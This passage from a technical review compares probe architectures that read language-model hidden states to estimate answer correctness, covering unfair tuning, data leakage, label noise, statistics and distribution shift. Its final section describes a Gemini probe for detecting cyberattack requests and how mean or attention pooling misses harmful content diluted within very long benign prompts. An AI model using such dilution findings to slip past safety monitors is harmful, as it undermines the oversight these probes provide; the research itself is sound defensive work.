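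A cleaner comparison changes only one part of the probe. Zeng and colleagues kept the classifier of their last-token probe and added attention pooling, which needed just one new vector of weights. Probe size can't explain the improvement, but it could come from reading more tokens or from learning which ones matter. Testing a mean-pooled probe with the same classifier would separate these two effects.

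### Equal settings can be unfair

Training settings that suit one probe architecture may work badly for another, so comparisons can be unfair when researchers train all their probes with the same learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), as they often do. *Reasoning Theater* tried nine combinations of these settings for its attention probe on DeepSeek-R1. The probe's accuracy at predicting the model's final answer ranged from 25%, no better than guessing, to 88%. The linear probe was trained with the combination that had worked best for the attention probe, and it reached 32%.

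Even a tuned linear probe would probably have performed much worse than the attention probe, because it uses a single token at an arbitrary point in the reasoning, while the attention probe uses every token up to that point. This advantage comes from access to more tokens, which a mean-pooled linear probe could also have had.

Baselines that don't use hidden states need the same care. Subhnil and colleagues set a margin of 0.05 AUROC in advance for their Transformer probe to beat a baseline trained on text features. The probe missed that margin against boosted decision trees, which it beat by only 0.035 on the 4B model and 0.036 on the 8B model. It beat logistic regression on the same features by 0.059 and 0.071, so it would have passed if they had used only that weaker baseline.

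Mistakes in storing hidden states can also be mistaken for effects of architecture. In about half of the solutions in Subhnil and colleagues' data, a padding error replaced the final step's hidden state with one from an earlier step. Such an error should hurt a last-token probe more than a probe that averages over many tokens.

### Five probes on the same hidden states

Salehmohamed and colleagues avoided some of these problems by training five probes on the same hidden states, with the same labels and loss. The base model, LLaMA-2-7B, answered questions from SQuAD v2, a version of SQuAD in which some questions have no answer in the passage and the model should say so. These are the five designs:

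- The pooled perceptron averages all hidden states over layers and tokens and feeds the single average to a perceptron.
- The layer-wise perceptron averages over tokens within each layer, turns each layer's average into one number and adds up the 32 numbers.
- The flat Transformer shortens all 32 × 96 hidden states, adds position codes and applies self-attention to the whole set at once.
- The hierarchical Transformer applies self-attention among the tokens of each layer, pools each layer into one vector and then applies self-attention across layers.
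- The layer-attention Transformer uses learned queries to combine the layers at each token, then applies self-attention across tokens.

The probes were compared by five-fold cross-validation on 10,500 answers. The answers were divided into five parts, and each probe was trained on four and tested on the fifth, in rotation, so that each part was used for testing once. Each probe was also trained on a single split of those answers, and the probes were finally scored on a separate test set of 5,000. The table gives AUROCs, with the standard deviation over the five folds.

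| Probe | Cross-validation | Single split | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled perceptron | 0.756 ± 0.008 | 0.727 | 0.744 |
| Layer-wise perceptron | 0.800 ± 0.011 | 0.792 | 0.807 |
| Flat Transformer | 0.852 ± 0.005 | 0.854 | 0.849 |
| Hierarchical Transformer | 0.849 ± 0.009 | 0.858 | 0.858 |
| Layer-attention Transformer | 0.828 ± 0.007 | 0.838 | 0.829 |

The flat Transformer scored best in cross-validation, by 0.0025, and the hierarchical Transformer scored best on the test set, by 0.009. These gaps are so small that neither result is good evidence that one design is better. The best-calibrated probe also changed, from the layer-attention Transformer in cross-validation to the hierarchical one on the test set.

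All three Transformers beat both perceptrons every time, and their lead over the layer-wise perceptron was 2 to 5 points on the test set. That lead is probably real, but attention may not be the reason for it. Both perceptrons average over tokens before any learned layer, which removes differences between tokens that the Transformers can still use. The study includes no attention-pooled probe and no linear probe on a well-chosen layer, either of which might have closed much of the gap.

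The shared settings may also have hurt the pooled perceptron's performance. When Salehmohamed and colleagues scored the five probes on about 10,000 answers from the training pool, the perceptron had the highest AUROC, 0.953, compared with 0.895 for the hierarchical Transformer. So it had plenty of capacity and overfitted. A lower learning rate or stronger weight decay might have helped it more than a new architecture.

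The paper gives a total of 15,000 answers, but the 10,500 in the training pool and the 5,000 in the test set add up to 15,500. This may be a slip, but if the total is right, 500 test answers were also in the training pool. SQuAD v2 also has several questions about each passage, and the paper doesn't mention keeping them in the same split.

### Labels from another language model

A language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, labeled each answer by whether the passage supported it. Salehmohamed and colleagues report no check of these labels against human judgments. How much this matters depends on what kind of labeling errors the model makes.

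Suppose a share a of the answers labelled right are really wrong, a share b of those labelled wrong are really right, and the mistakes are otherwise random. A probe with a true AUROC of A then has a measured AUROC of

0.5 + (1 − a − b)(A − 0.5).

If a and b are both 0.1, two probes with true AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.85 have measured AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.78. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 4, but the better probe stays ahead. Random mistakes therefore make differences between architectures harder to detect, but they don't favour either architecture.

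Systematic mistakes by the judge are worse than random ones. If the judge tends to accept long, fluent answers, a probe can raise its score by learning to detect length and fluency. A more flexible probe may learn this bias better, so the ranking of architectures could change under human labels. Checking a few hundred test answers by hand would give some idea of the risk.

### Several architectures on generated code

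Computer programs allow a more objective label because a researcher can run them. In the master's thesis *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) labeled programs from four open models with the test suites of LiveCodeBench, which has algorithmic problems, and BigCodeBench, which has tasks that depend heavily on software libraries. Klassert kept all programs for the same problem on the same side of each split.

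All the probes read the base model's final layer. The boosted decision trees and the two-layer perceptron read only the last token of the code. The LSTM read every token from the start of the code to the end of the response. These are the AUROCs, with BigCodeBench in its short-instruction form:

| Base model | LiveCodeBench: trees | Perceptron | LSTM | BigCodeBench: trees | Perceptron | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
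| Qwen3-Coder | 0.903 | 0.906 | 0.890 | 0.684 | 0.695 | 0.652 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.861 | 0.852 | 0.851 | 0.637 | 0.657 | 0.652 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.891 | 0.884 | 0.785 | 0.642 | 0.638 | 0.642 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.854 | 0.856 | 0.814 | 0.731 | 0.741 | 0.724 |

The trees and the perceptron never differed by more than 2 points, and neither was consistently ahead. The choice of benchmark affected the results far more than the choice of probe. The LSTM beat the best result from four single-token positions in only one of eight cases. A version that used only the states at line ends did so in three cases, all on BigCodeBench.

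Klassert suggests that the extra tokens mostly add redundancy and noise. That seems right, but the LSTM's input included the token that the other probes read, so the LSTM could in principle have ignored the rest. Its 10-point deficit on Nemotron therefore comes from a failure of training, not a lack of information. The perceptron and the LSTM each got ten tuning runs, although the LSTM had about twice as many settings to tune. Giving each design the same number of runs can leave the more complicated one less well tuned.

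A more flexible probe sometimes helps. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used probes to predict, before a model began to answer, whether it would succeed. Perceptrons gave little or no improvement over linear probes in ordinary use. But when GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at length and took a majority vote over five attempts, the perceptron had an AUROC of 0.76 and the linear probe 0.64. A gap that large is hard to attribute to tuning alone, so a result from one setting may not hold in another.

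### Keeping test questions out of training

Subhnil and colleagues measured what happens when related answers appear in both the training and held-out sets. They had four solutions to nearly all of their 35,854 mathematics problems. They first held out 30% of the solutions at random, without grouping them by problem. For 97.6% of the held-out solutions, the training set contained another solution to the same problem. This is about what chance predicts, because the probability that all three of the other solutions are also held out is 0.3³, or 2.7%.

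They then retrained the probe with all solutions to a problem on the same side of the data split. The last row of the table shows how much more often wrong solutions received a confidence of at least 0.5 when they had become unrecoverable partway than when the model could still have recovered at every point tested. The comparison adjusts for length, difficulty and other factors.

| Measure | 4B, split by solution | 4B, split by problem | 8B, split by solution | 8B, split by problem |
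|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.817 | 0.814 | 0.817 | 0.809 |
| ECE | 0.027 | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.024 |
| Difference between kinds of error | 8.5 points | 3.7 points | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |

A leak can change a study's conclusion even when it barely affects AUROC. Here, AUROC fell by less than a point on both models. But Subhnil and colleagues had decided in advance that a difference below 8 points would not count, and the 4B model's result in the last row was well below that limit with the stricter split. It would have been above the limit with the looser one.

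Leakage had a much larger effect on AUROC, up to 13 points, in Sharma and colleagues' experiments. With ten answers to each question and three quarters of the data used for training, a random split of the answers would put about 94% of questions in both the training and test sets (1 − 0.75¹⁰). Their answers were short and came from beam sampling, which keeps the most likely continuations at each step, so many probably differed by only a word or two. Long mathematical solutions to the same problem vary more, which may be why leakage helped Subhnil and colleagues' probe so little.

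Other studies have found effects ranging from almost none to a reversal. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), keeping all variants of a problem together changed AUROC by at most 0.003 on five models. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), duplicate hidden states pushed AUROC close to 1.0 even for controls meant to contain no signal. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels. When a random split separated the pairs, the probe often gave a test example the label of its twin, which was wrong. Accuracy at one layer was 24% with the random split and 56% when the pairs stayed together.

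Leaks between training and test data can also distort a comparison between architectures, because they raise scores more for probes that memorise individual examples easily. Splitting the data by question removes most of the problem. Questions that share a passage, person or template should also be kept on the same side of the split.

### Random-label controls

Random labels give another check on a probe. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a version for part-of-speech tagging, in which each distinct word gets a random tag that it keeps wherever it occurs. The tags follow no rule, so a probe can predict them well only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. If two probes both reach 97% on the real tags, but the first reaches 70% on the random tags and the second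 reaches 95%, the second may owe much of its success to memorisation.

*Reasoning Theater* used a simpler control, training an identical attention probe on random labels. This probe predicted the model's final answer 28% of the time, which was chance level, compared with 88% for the probe trained on real labels. The control rules out the possibility that the 88% arose because the model favours certain answer letters or because one of the many layers did well by luck.

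The paper also concludes that the attention probe was reading out information rather than doing separate computation. The random-label control can't show this, because even a probe able to solve the questions would stay at chance if it were trained on random labels. The results by layer are better evidence. The attention probe worked from about layer 20 onwards but not before. The earlier layers process the same text, so a probe that was solving the questions itself should have had some success there too.

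For the same reason, this kind of control is little help in judging which architecture is better. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffled the labels of a three-way task on 13 models and got an average accuracy of 33%, which any architecture should get on new examples if the procedure is sound. *PARALLAX* (2026) includes an even weaker check that shuffles only the test labels, so the average AUROC is 0.5 whatever the probe has learned.

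Researchers can use more specific controls to find out what a confidence probe relies on. They can give all answers to a question the same random label. An AUROC clearly above 0.5 would then mean that the probe recognises questions from training. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled labels only among states at the same position in the reasoning. A confidence study could shuffle labels among answers of similar length in the same way. If a probe scored 0.85 on the real labels and 0.75 on the shuffled ones, length alone would account for much of its performance.

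These controls work best for comparing probes on the same hidden states. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the hidden states came from a model with random weights. The control score therefore depends on the hidden states as well as the probe.

### How large a gap could be chance?

Suppose a probe classifies 80% of 1,000 test answers correctly. The standard error of that figure is

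√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 0.0126,

or about 1.3 points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 77.5% to 82.5%. If two such probes had separate test sets, the standard error of the gap between them would be about 1.8 points. A lead of one or two points would mean very little.

Testing both probes on the same answers helps, because the answers on which they agree cancel out. Let b be the number that only the first probe gets right and c the number that only the second gets right. The gap is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

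√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Here are three ways in which one probe could score 81% and the other 79% on the same 1,000 answers:

| Only the first is right | Only the second is right | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 0.6 points | 3.2 |
| 60 | 40 | 1.0 points | 2.0 |
| 110 | 90 | 1.4 points | 1.4 |

The same 2-point lead is strong evidence in the first row, borderline in the second and weak in the third. If a paper reports only the two accuracies, readers can't tell these cases apart. Detecting small gaps also requires a large test set. If two probes disagree on 10% of the answers, detecting a true 1-point gap 80% of the time takes about 7,800 answers.

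These formulas assume that the answers are independent. If the 1,000 answers are ten attempts at each of 100 questions, and results for the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of one probe's accuracy rises from 1.3 to about 3 points. A bootstrap that resamples whole questions accounts for this correlation and also works for AUROC. The researcher draws questions at random with replacement, keeps all the answers to each, computes both probes' AUROCs and takes the difference. Repeating this a thousand times or more shows how much the difference varies. Subhnil and colleagues resampled problems this way.

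A paired test on one trained copy of each probe doesn't account for the randomness of training. Over five runs, each with new starting weights and a new split, the AUROC of Subhnil and colleagues' probe had a standard deviation of 0.5 points on the 4B model and 0.8 on the 8B model. Two single runs of the same design would therefore differ by 0.5 to 1 point on average. Averaging five runs of each design reduces the standard error that this randomness adds to the difference between two designs' average AUROCs to 0.3 to 0.5 points.

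Choosing the probe with the highest test score also biases that score upward. If five equally good probes had independent errors with a standard deviation of one point, the best score would be about 1.2 points too high on average. In the five-probe study, each test AUROC has a standard error of about 0.7 points, assuming roughly a quarter of the answers were wrong. With that much error, it is unsurprising that two designs less than a point apart swapped ranks.

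### A minimum protocol

A fair comparison doesn't need much computing power once the hidden states are in storage. Ten tuning runs and five final runs for each of five designs make 75 runs. At the 10 to 27 minutes that ACT-ViT took to train, that is between 13 and 34 hours on one graphics card. A comparison should at least do the following:

1. Use the same stored states and labels for every design, and check a sample of both by hand.
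2. Split by question, keeping together any questions that share a passage or template, and set aside a test set until every choice is final.
3. Give every design the same layers and tokens. If a design can't use them all, add a simple probe with the same restricted input.
4. Include a linear probe on the best validation layer, a mean-pooled probe and a well-tuned classifier that reads only the text.
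5. Use the same loss, tune each design separately with more runs for those with more settings, and report the number of weights. If the sizes differ greatly, also train versions of similar size.
6. Decide in advance how large a gap would matter.
7. Train each final design at least five times, and give an interval for the gap from a paired bootstrap over questions.
8. Report AUROC over all answers and, where there are several answers per question, within questions. Report ECE after rescaling every probe's output in the same way on validation data.
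9. Test the proposed explanation directly. A claim about locality needs a shuffling control, and a claim about attention needs a version that reads the same states without it.

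## Does the choice of architecture matter when the questions change?

Even when researchers split their data by question, the test questions usually come from the same dataset as the training questions. An operator can't count on that, because users bring up new subjects and ask for longer or shorter answers. Such a difference between the training data and the data in use is a distribution shift. Most probes get much worse when the subject or task changes, whatever their architecture. When only the length changes, the pooling rule can matter a great deal. (A change of base model is a separate problem, for which ACT-ViT needs a new linear adapter and which Gnosis faced only within one model family.)

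### How a probe can learn the dataset instead of the error

Cross-entropy rewards any feature of the hidden states that goes along with right answers in the training data, whether or not it has anything to do with being right. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found a clear case in RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people marked content that the source material did not support. It covers three tasks. For LLaMA-2-7B, the published test figures match these counts:

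| Task | Answers | Flawed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Turning structured data into prose | 150 | 123 |
| Answering questions | 150 | 52 |
| Summarizing | 150 | 51 |

A rule that labels every data-to-prose answer flawed and every other answer sound gets an AUROC of 0.71. On the same answers, SAPLMA scored 0.70 and ReDeEP, a specialized detector that uses attention and feed-forward outputs, scored 0.73. The rule catches 123 of the 226 flawed answers (54%) and wrongly flags 27 of the 224 sound ones (12%), and the AUROC of a yes-or-no rule is 0.5 plus half the difference between those two rates. Within single tasks, where the rule can't distinguish flawed answers from sound ones, ReDeEP scored between 0.40 and 0.64.

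The task is also very easy to detect. A logistic regression on the last token's final-layer state identified the data-to-prose task perfectly, perhaps because those prompts contain data in a special format. When Dubanowska and colleagues trained probes on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.51, a random forest 0.50 and SAPLMA, a perceptron, 0.55. All three were close to guessing, and the perceptron was hardly more robust than logistic regression.

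A flexible architecture could make this problem worse, because it can detect more shortcuts and fit a separate rule to each kind of question in the training data. It could also help if the training data mix several tasks, because a linear probe has to score them all along one direction, while a larger network might find a sign of error that appears only when several coordinates are combined. But the training data would have to be varied enough to make the shortcuts unreliable.

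### Different datasets, different directions

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, give some reason to expect little benefit from more flexible probes. They used three base models with seven or eight billion weights and three datasets that pair factual and invented texts. Scoring texts only along the direction between the two groups' average hidden states gave an AUROC of 0.834. Logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights reached 0.952 and matched or beat twelve alternative designs. Averaging five such regressions from different layers gave 0.954, compared with 0.928 for CLAP, the attention probe across layers, on the same stored states. Lee and colleagues suggest that complex probes often fit noise in the roughly 4,000 coordinates of the hidden states.

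They also report that removing the main direction cut AUROC to 0.499. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a linear classifier can hardly separate two groups with the same average, and a nonlinear signal could remain. The more complex designs did no better, which is more convincing, though that result comes from paired texts and may not hold for answers the base model wrote itself.

The directions for different datasets were roughly at right angles to each other. A simple model shows why that matters. Let d be the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, and let θ be the angle between the probe's direction and the new dataset's direction. If the states in each group have a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction, then

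AUROC = Φ(d cos θ / √2),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Lee and colleagues found values of d between 1.2 and 1.6. With d = 1.4, AUROC is 0.84 when the directions coincide, 0.69 when they are 60 degrees apart and 0.5 when they are at right angles. A larger network trained only on the old dataset has no way of knowing where the new direction lies.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found little similarity between probes trained on different tasks, and a mixture of several probes did not transfer reliably either. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) also reports nearly orthogonal directions for different tasks.

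Some probes do transfer to new kinds of questions, however. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined earlier probes that learned from true and false comparisons of numbers and then judged Spanish–English translations with 97% accuracy. A classifier that saw only the wording got 49%, so shared wording can't explain the transfer. The probes judged short statements written by other people, which may be an easier case. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that transfer got much worse when checking a statement took even a few more steps.

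The kind of change also matters. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that linear probes for medical questions still worked well when the style of language changed but failed to transfer between two collections of exam questions. Evidently, datasets that look alike to a person can still differ in ways that affect a probe.

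### InternalInspector on unfamiliar datasets

Beigi and colleagues tested InternalInspector's CNN under two kinds of shift. In one, they trained it on another dataset from the same category, such as CommonsenseQA for a test on BoolQ. In the other, they trained it on all four datasets from the other two categories. SciQA, a set of science questions, replaced TriviaQA here. The table gives the share of answers the CNN correctly classified as right or wrong.

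| Test dataset | Trained on same dataset | Trained on same category | Trained on other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQA | 0.836 | 0.737 | 0.619 |
| MMLU | 0.815 | 0.707 | 0.598 |
| BoolQ | 0.812 | 0.694 | 0.592 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.763 | 0.673 | 0.585 |
| SQuAD | 0.807 | 0.683 | 0.594 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.791 | 0.698 | 0.539 |
| Average | 0.804 | 0.699 | 0.588 |

Training on one dataset from the same category as the test dataset worked better than training on four from other categories. Beigi and colleagues note that even the results in the last column are comparable with those of baselines trained on the test dataset itself. One of these baselines, SAPLMA, scored 0.606 on MMLU, but it was a weak one.

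Some of the fall in accuracy may come from worse calibration rather than worse ranking, because accuracy at a fixed cut-off depends on both. The results also don't show whether convolution helped or hurt, because Beigi and colleagues did not test the Transformer or SAPLMA on the same shifts.

### Over 2,000 probes under five conditions

The most thorough comparison comes from Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. They trained more than 2,000 probes, mostly on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and always used 1,800 training examples unless they were testing the effect of more data. Three of their six test datasets have short answers, of about two words on average. The other three have longer ones, of about 37 words. For each test dataset, they trained probes on one of the following:

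- the same dataset
- nine other datasets, covering both question answering and summarization
- one other dataset from the same task
- several datasets from the other task (summaries if the test was on questions, and the reverse)
- one dataset from the other task

Their measure is the prediction-rejection ratio, or PRR, which measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as an operator withholds the least confident ones first. Withholding answers at random scores 0, withholding them in the best possible order scores 1, and a negative score is worse than random.

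These are the results for Llama on short answers. The last row uses only the probability that the base model assigned to its own answer, without a probe.

| Method | Same dataset | Nine others | One, same task | Several, other task | One, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| SAPLMA, final layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Transformer, one layer | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
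| Transformer, two layers | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.27 | −0.36 |
| Answer probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

SAPLMA on the middle layer and both Transformers scored the same on the training dataset but very differently when the questions changed, so testing only on the training dataset would not have revealed the difference. None of these probes beat the plain answer probability once the questions changed. On longer answers, the best probe scored 0.32 on the training dataset and at most 0.12 under any shift, while the answer probability was no better than random.

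Linear probes still did well on each dataset when Stacey and colleagues trained them on that dataset, so the hidden states still carried information about correctness. But the relation between hidden states and correctness changed from one dataset to another, as the near-orthogonal directions suggest.

### Architectures on the same middle-layer states

The Transformers in that table take attention weights and token probabilities as input, which may explain their poor results. Stacey and colleagues therefore gave every architecture the middle layer's hidden states. The scores below are averages over both base models and three datasets, two with short answers and one with longer ones.

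| Architecture | Same dataset | Nine others | Several, other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA (four layers) | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| SAPLMA, two layers | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| SAPLMA, three layers | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| SAPLMA, five layers | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Transformer, one layer | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Transformer, two layers | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Linear, gradient descent | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
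| Linear, exact solution | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Linear, exact solution with ridge penalty | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Linear, exact solution after reducing the coordinates | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

Stacey and colleagues conclude that architecture makes little difference to robustness, except that linear probes can be much less robust. That weakness came from how the linear probes were fitted. The linear probe trained by gradient descent has the best score of all on the other task (0.26), and the one fitted exactly has the worst (0.05). Llama's states have 4,096 coordinates and there were only 1,800 examples, so an exact least-squares fit can reproduce every training label, including the noise. Gradient descent that stops early tends to avoid this. The exactly fitted probe was also the worst on its own dataset, so it was a poor probe even without a change of task.

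Most of the other gaps are too small to interpret, since the main results come from one training run each. When Stacey and colleagues repeated SAPLMA's training on Llama five times, the standard deviation of the three-dataset average was 0.01 on the same dataset, 0.03 with nine others and 0.05 on the other task. The two-layer Transformer scored lower on the other task (0.13 against 0.25), and that gap is large enough that it may be real. If so, it would be weak evidence against the more flexible design.

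The comparison is also a weaker test of attention than it seems. According to the description of the experiment, the probes read the average state over the answer's tokens. If the Transformers received only this average, self-attention had no separate tokens to compare and could not have shown an advantage. The experiment also didn't include a convolutional network. The results are good evidence that adding layers to a probe doesn't help when it reads a single averaged vector, but they don't rule out a benefit from reading the language model's layers and tokens separately.

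### What improved robustness

The choice of input mattered more. On six base models, Stacey and colleagues compared layers and ways of pooling while keeping SAPLMA's architecture the same:

| Input | Same dataset | Nine others | Several, other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, average over answer tokens | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Final layer, average over answer tokens | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
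| Middle layer, last answer token | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The first column alone gives little reason to prefer any of the three. The final layer is probably weak partly because its states are close to the choice of the next word, which varies with the task. The last token may have a similar problem, since its state depends on how an answer usually ends.

The training labels mattered too. Most of the probes learned from labels produced by AlignScore, an automatic measure of whether an answer agrees with the reference. On PubmedQA, a set of medical questions with longer answers, AlignScore gave low scores to answers that said only yes or no, a pattern that probes can easily learn. When GPT-5 provided both the training and test labels, PRR on PubmedQA rose from 0.39 to 0.69 for the probe trained on the same dataset, from 0.04 to 0.31 for the one trained with nine others, and from 0.19 to 0.46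 for the one trained on the other task. But when the same-dataset probe trained on GPT-5's labels was tested against AlignScore's labels, its PRR was −0.08. The two labeling methods evidently use different standards for long answers.

More data of the same kind did not reliably help. Llama's PRR on the other task fell from 0.30 to 0.17 with twice as many training examples, then rose to 0.32 with four times as many. Variety may matter more than quantity. Testing the Limits notes that training on more than 40 datasets improved transfer in earlier work.

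Stacey and colleagues also tried falling back on the answer probability for unfamiliar questions. They measured how far an answer's hidden state lay from the training data and converted that distance to a rank R between 0 and 1. The answer probability got a weight of R + 0.5, capped at 1, and the probe got the rest. On Llama's short answers, the combination scored 0.61 with nine other training datasets, higher than either part alone. Under the larger shifts it scored 0.57, the same as the answer probability alone, so the method had in effect stopped using the probe. That is sensible for short answers, but it doesn't help with longer ones, where the answer probability is useless.

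### A better loss compared with a larger network

When Khanmohammadi and colleagues re-tested InternalInspector's CNN, they built distribution shift into the benchmark. They trained every probe on 20,000 questions about photographs from one dataset, GQA. Of the 30,514 test questions, 41% were new ones from GQA. The rest came from six other datasets, which covered invented objects, medical images, college-level problems (in two versions), financial charts and open-ended dialogue. The five base models had between 4.5 and 27 billion active weights.

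Their own method, BICR, is a perceptron on one hidden state, taken from the final layer just before the answer begins. During training, it also receives the hidden state that the base model computes when a black rectangle replaces the image. For every question that the base model answered correctly, an additional penalty applies:

max(0, γ − (p_real − p_blank)),

where p_real and p_blank are the confidences with and without the image, and γ is the gap that training aims for. If γ is 0.2 and the confidences are 0.8 and 0.7, the penalty is 0.1. It disappears once p_blank falls to 0.6. The idea is that a correct answer should get less confidence if the model could not have seen what the question was about. A third penalty, on the squared error of the confidence, improves calibration. In use, the probe needs only the real image.

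P(I Know), named after the probability that Kadavath and colleagues predicted, has the same architecture and tuning as BICR but uses cross-entropy alone. These are the averages over the five base models:

| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.729 | 0.122 |
| InternalInspector's CNN | 0.749 | 0.083 |
| P(I Know) | 0.766 | 0.093 |
| BICR | 0.786 | 0.071 |

BICR had the best AUROC on all five base models, with 4 to 18 times fewer weights than the CNN's 11.3 million. The CNN's AUROC was higher than P(I Know)'s on two models and lower on three. It was 2.4 points higher on Qwen3-VL-8B and 5.5 points lower on LLaVA-NeXT-13B.

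With the architecture held constant, the new penalties raised AUROC by 2.1 points. Removing the ranking penalty from BICR lowered it by 3.3 points, and removing the squared-error penalty lowered it by 0.6. But P(I Know) and SAPLMA differ by 3.6 points, although both are perceptrons on a single hidden state. SAPLMA uses the state after the answer and was run with its published settings, so the choice of token and the tuning may matter as much as the loss.

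The gain from the ranking penalty also comes partly from new information, provided by a second pass through the base model, and not from a better loss alone. InternalInspector's contrastive loss, by comparison, reuses the correctness labels. A CNN could use the same new information, but Khanmohammadi and colleagues did not train one that way. They do show that a small network with informative training data can beat a much larger one that reads every layer.

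It is less certain how much of this advantage comes from robustness to new questions. The averages pool all seven test sets, so a probe can score better by detecting which set a question comes from, as with the three tasks in RAGTruth. BICR's calibration advantage grew when the sets were weighted equally, but its ranking advantage was less consistent on the medical, college and finance questions.

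### Word position as a shortcut

Even detectors without any training can depend on a shortcut. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven such detectors, each a fixed score for spotting objects that a model mentions in a caption but that are not in the picture. The baseline for comparison used only how far into the caption the object appears. Averaged over six base models, the baseline had an AUROC of 0.805 and the best detector 0.813. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the baseline beat all seven detectors.

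To see which detectors depended on position, Chen and colleagues deleted the sentences before an object, which moved it earlier in the caption. They also replaced those sentences with uninformative text, which removed their content but left the object in roughly the same place. The comparison showed that position accounted for about 93% and 98% of the change in two scores that add up attention weights, and 20% and 67% in two scores based on the similarity of hidden states. The result for attention is not very surprising, because every extra word in a caption takes a share of the attention that could otherwise go to the image.

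The shortcut works because models tend to describe prominent objects first and invent more of the objects they mention later. When Chen and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-13B to start with the smallest and least obvious objects, the two attention scores performed at nearly chance level. The scores had also kept almost all of their performance when a blank image replaced the real one, although a detector that checks the caption against the picture should do much worse without it.

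Trained probes could learn the same shortcut, and some architectures make that easier. A recurrent network or a Transformer with position codes can use position directly. Mean pooling ignores order, although the hidden states may still contain information about it. A more flexible probe could plausibly be less robust for this reason, but Chen and colleagues did not test any such probes.

Combining all seven scores with position in a logistic regression raised AUROC on LLaVA-1.5-13B from 0.83 for position alone to 0.89. This test used ordinary captions, where position is informative, so it doesn't show that the combination would still work if the order of description changed.

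Length is a related shortcut that researchers can easily check for. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), answer length alone had an AUROC of 0.664, but comparing only answers of similar length lowered the probe's AUROC just slightly, from 0.894 to 0.881. Subhnil and colleagues found a less reassuring result. Their length rule located errors better than two kinds of hidden-state probe in all 20 runs.

### Pooling over much longer inputs

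Architecture made a very large difference in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The Google DeepMind team trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks rather than wrong answers. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens that were mostly harmless code.

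Mean pooling fails on long prompts because harmless tokens dilute the score of the harmful ones. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score 10 each and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is 0.1, just above a cut-off of zero. In a prompt of a million tokens, it is almost −1. Attention pooling has the same problem, but at longer prompt lengths. If each harmful token gets 148 times the weight of a harmless one, the harmful passage has 94% of the total weight in the short prompt but only 1.5% in the long one.

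Taking the highest token score avoids this dilution, but makes false alarms more likely as the text gets longer. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the cut-off, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for 1,000 tokens and 63% for a million. Kramár and colleagues therefore also tried a compromise that takes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten neighbouring tokens, then uses the highest average.

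| Pooling rule | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest token score | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts as well | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Attention pooling seems to work on short prompts but is nearly useless on long ones. Using the highest token score is also risky, because a version with twenty learned scores per token instead of ten flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

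The window is a form of locality across tokens. It seems to help because a harmful request is a continuous passage, while false alarms may come from single stray tokens. Kramár and colleagues tried both rules on the same trained probe. With twenty sets of attention weights, the window cut false alarms on long prompts from 6.5% to 1.0% but raised the share of missed attacks from zero to 5.2%. With ten sets, it cut false alarms only from 1.9% to 1.2%. They did not compare the window with groups of ten scattered tokens, which would have tested whether adjacency itself matters.

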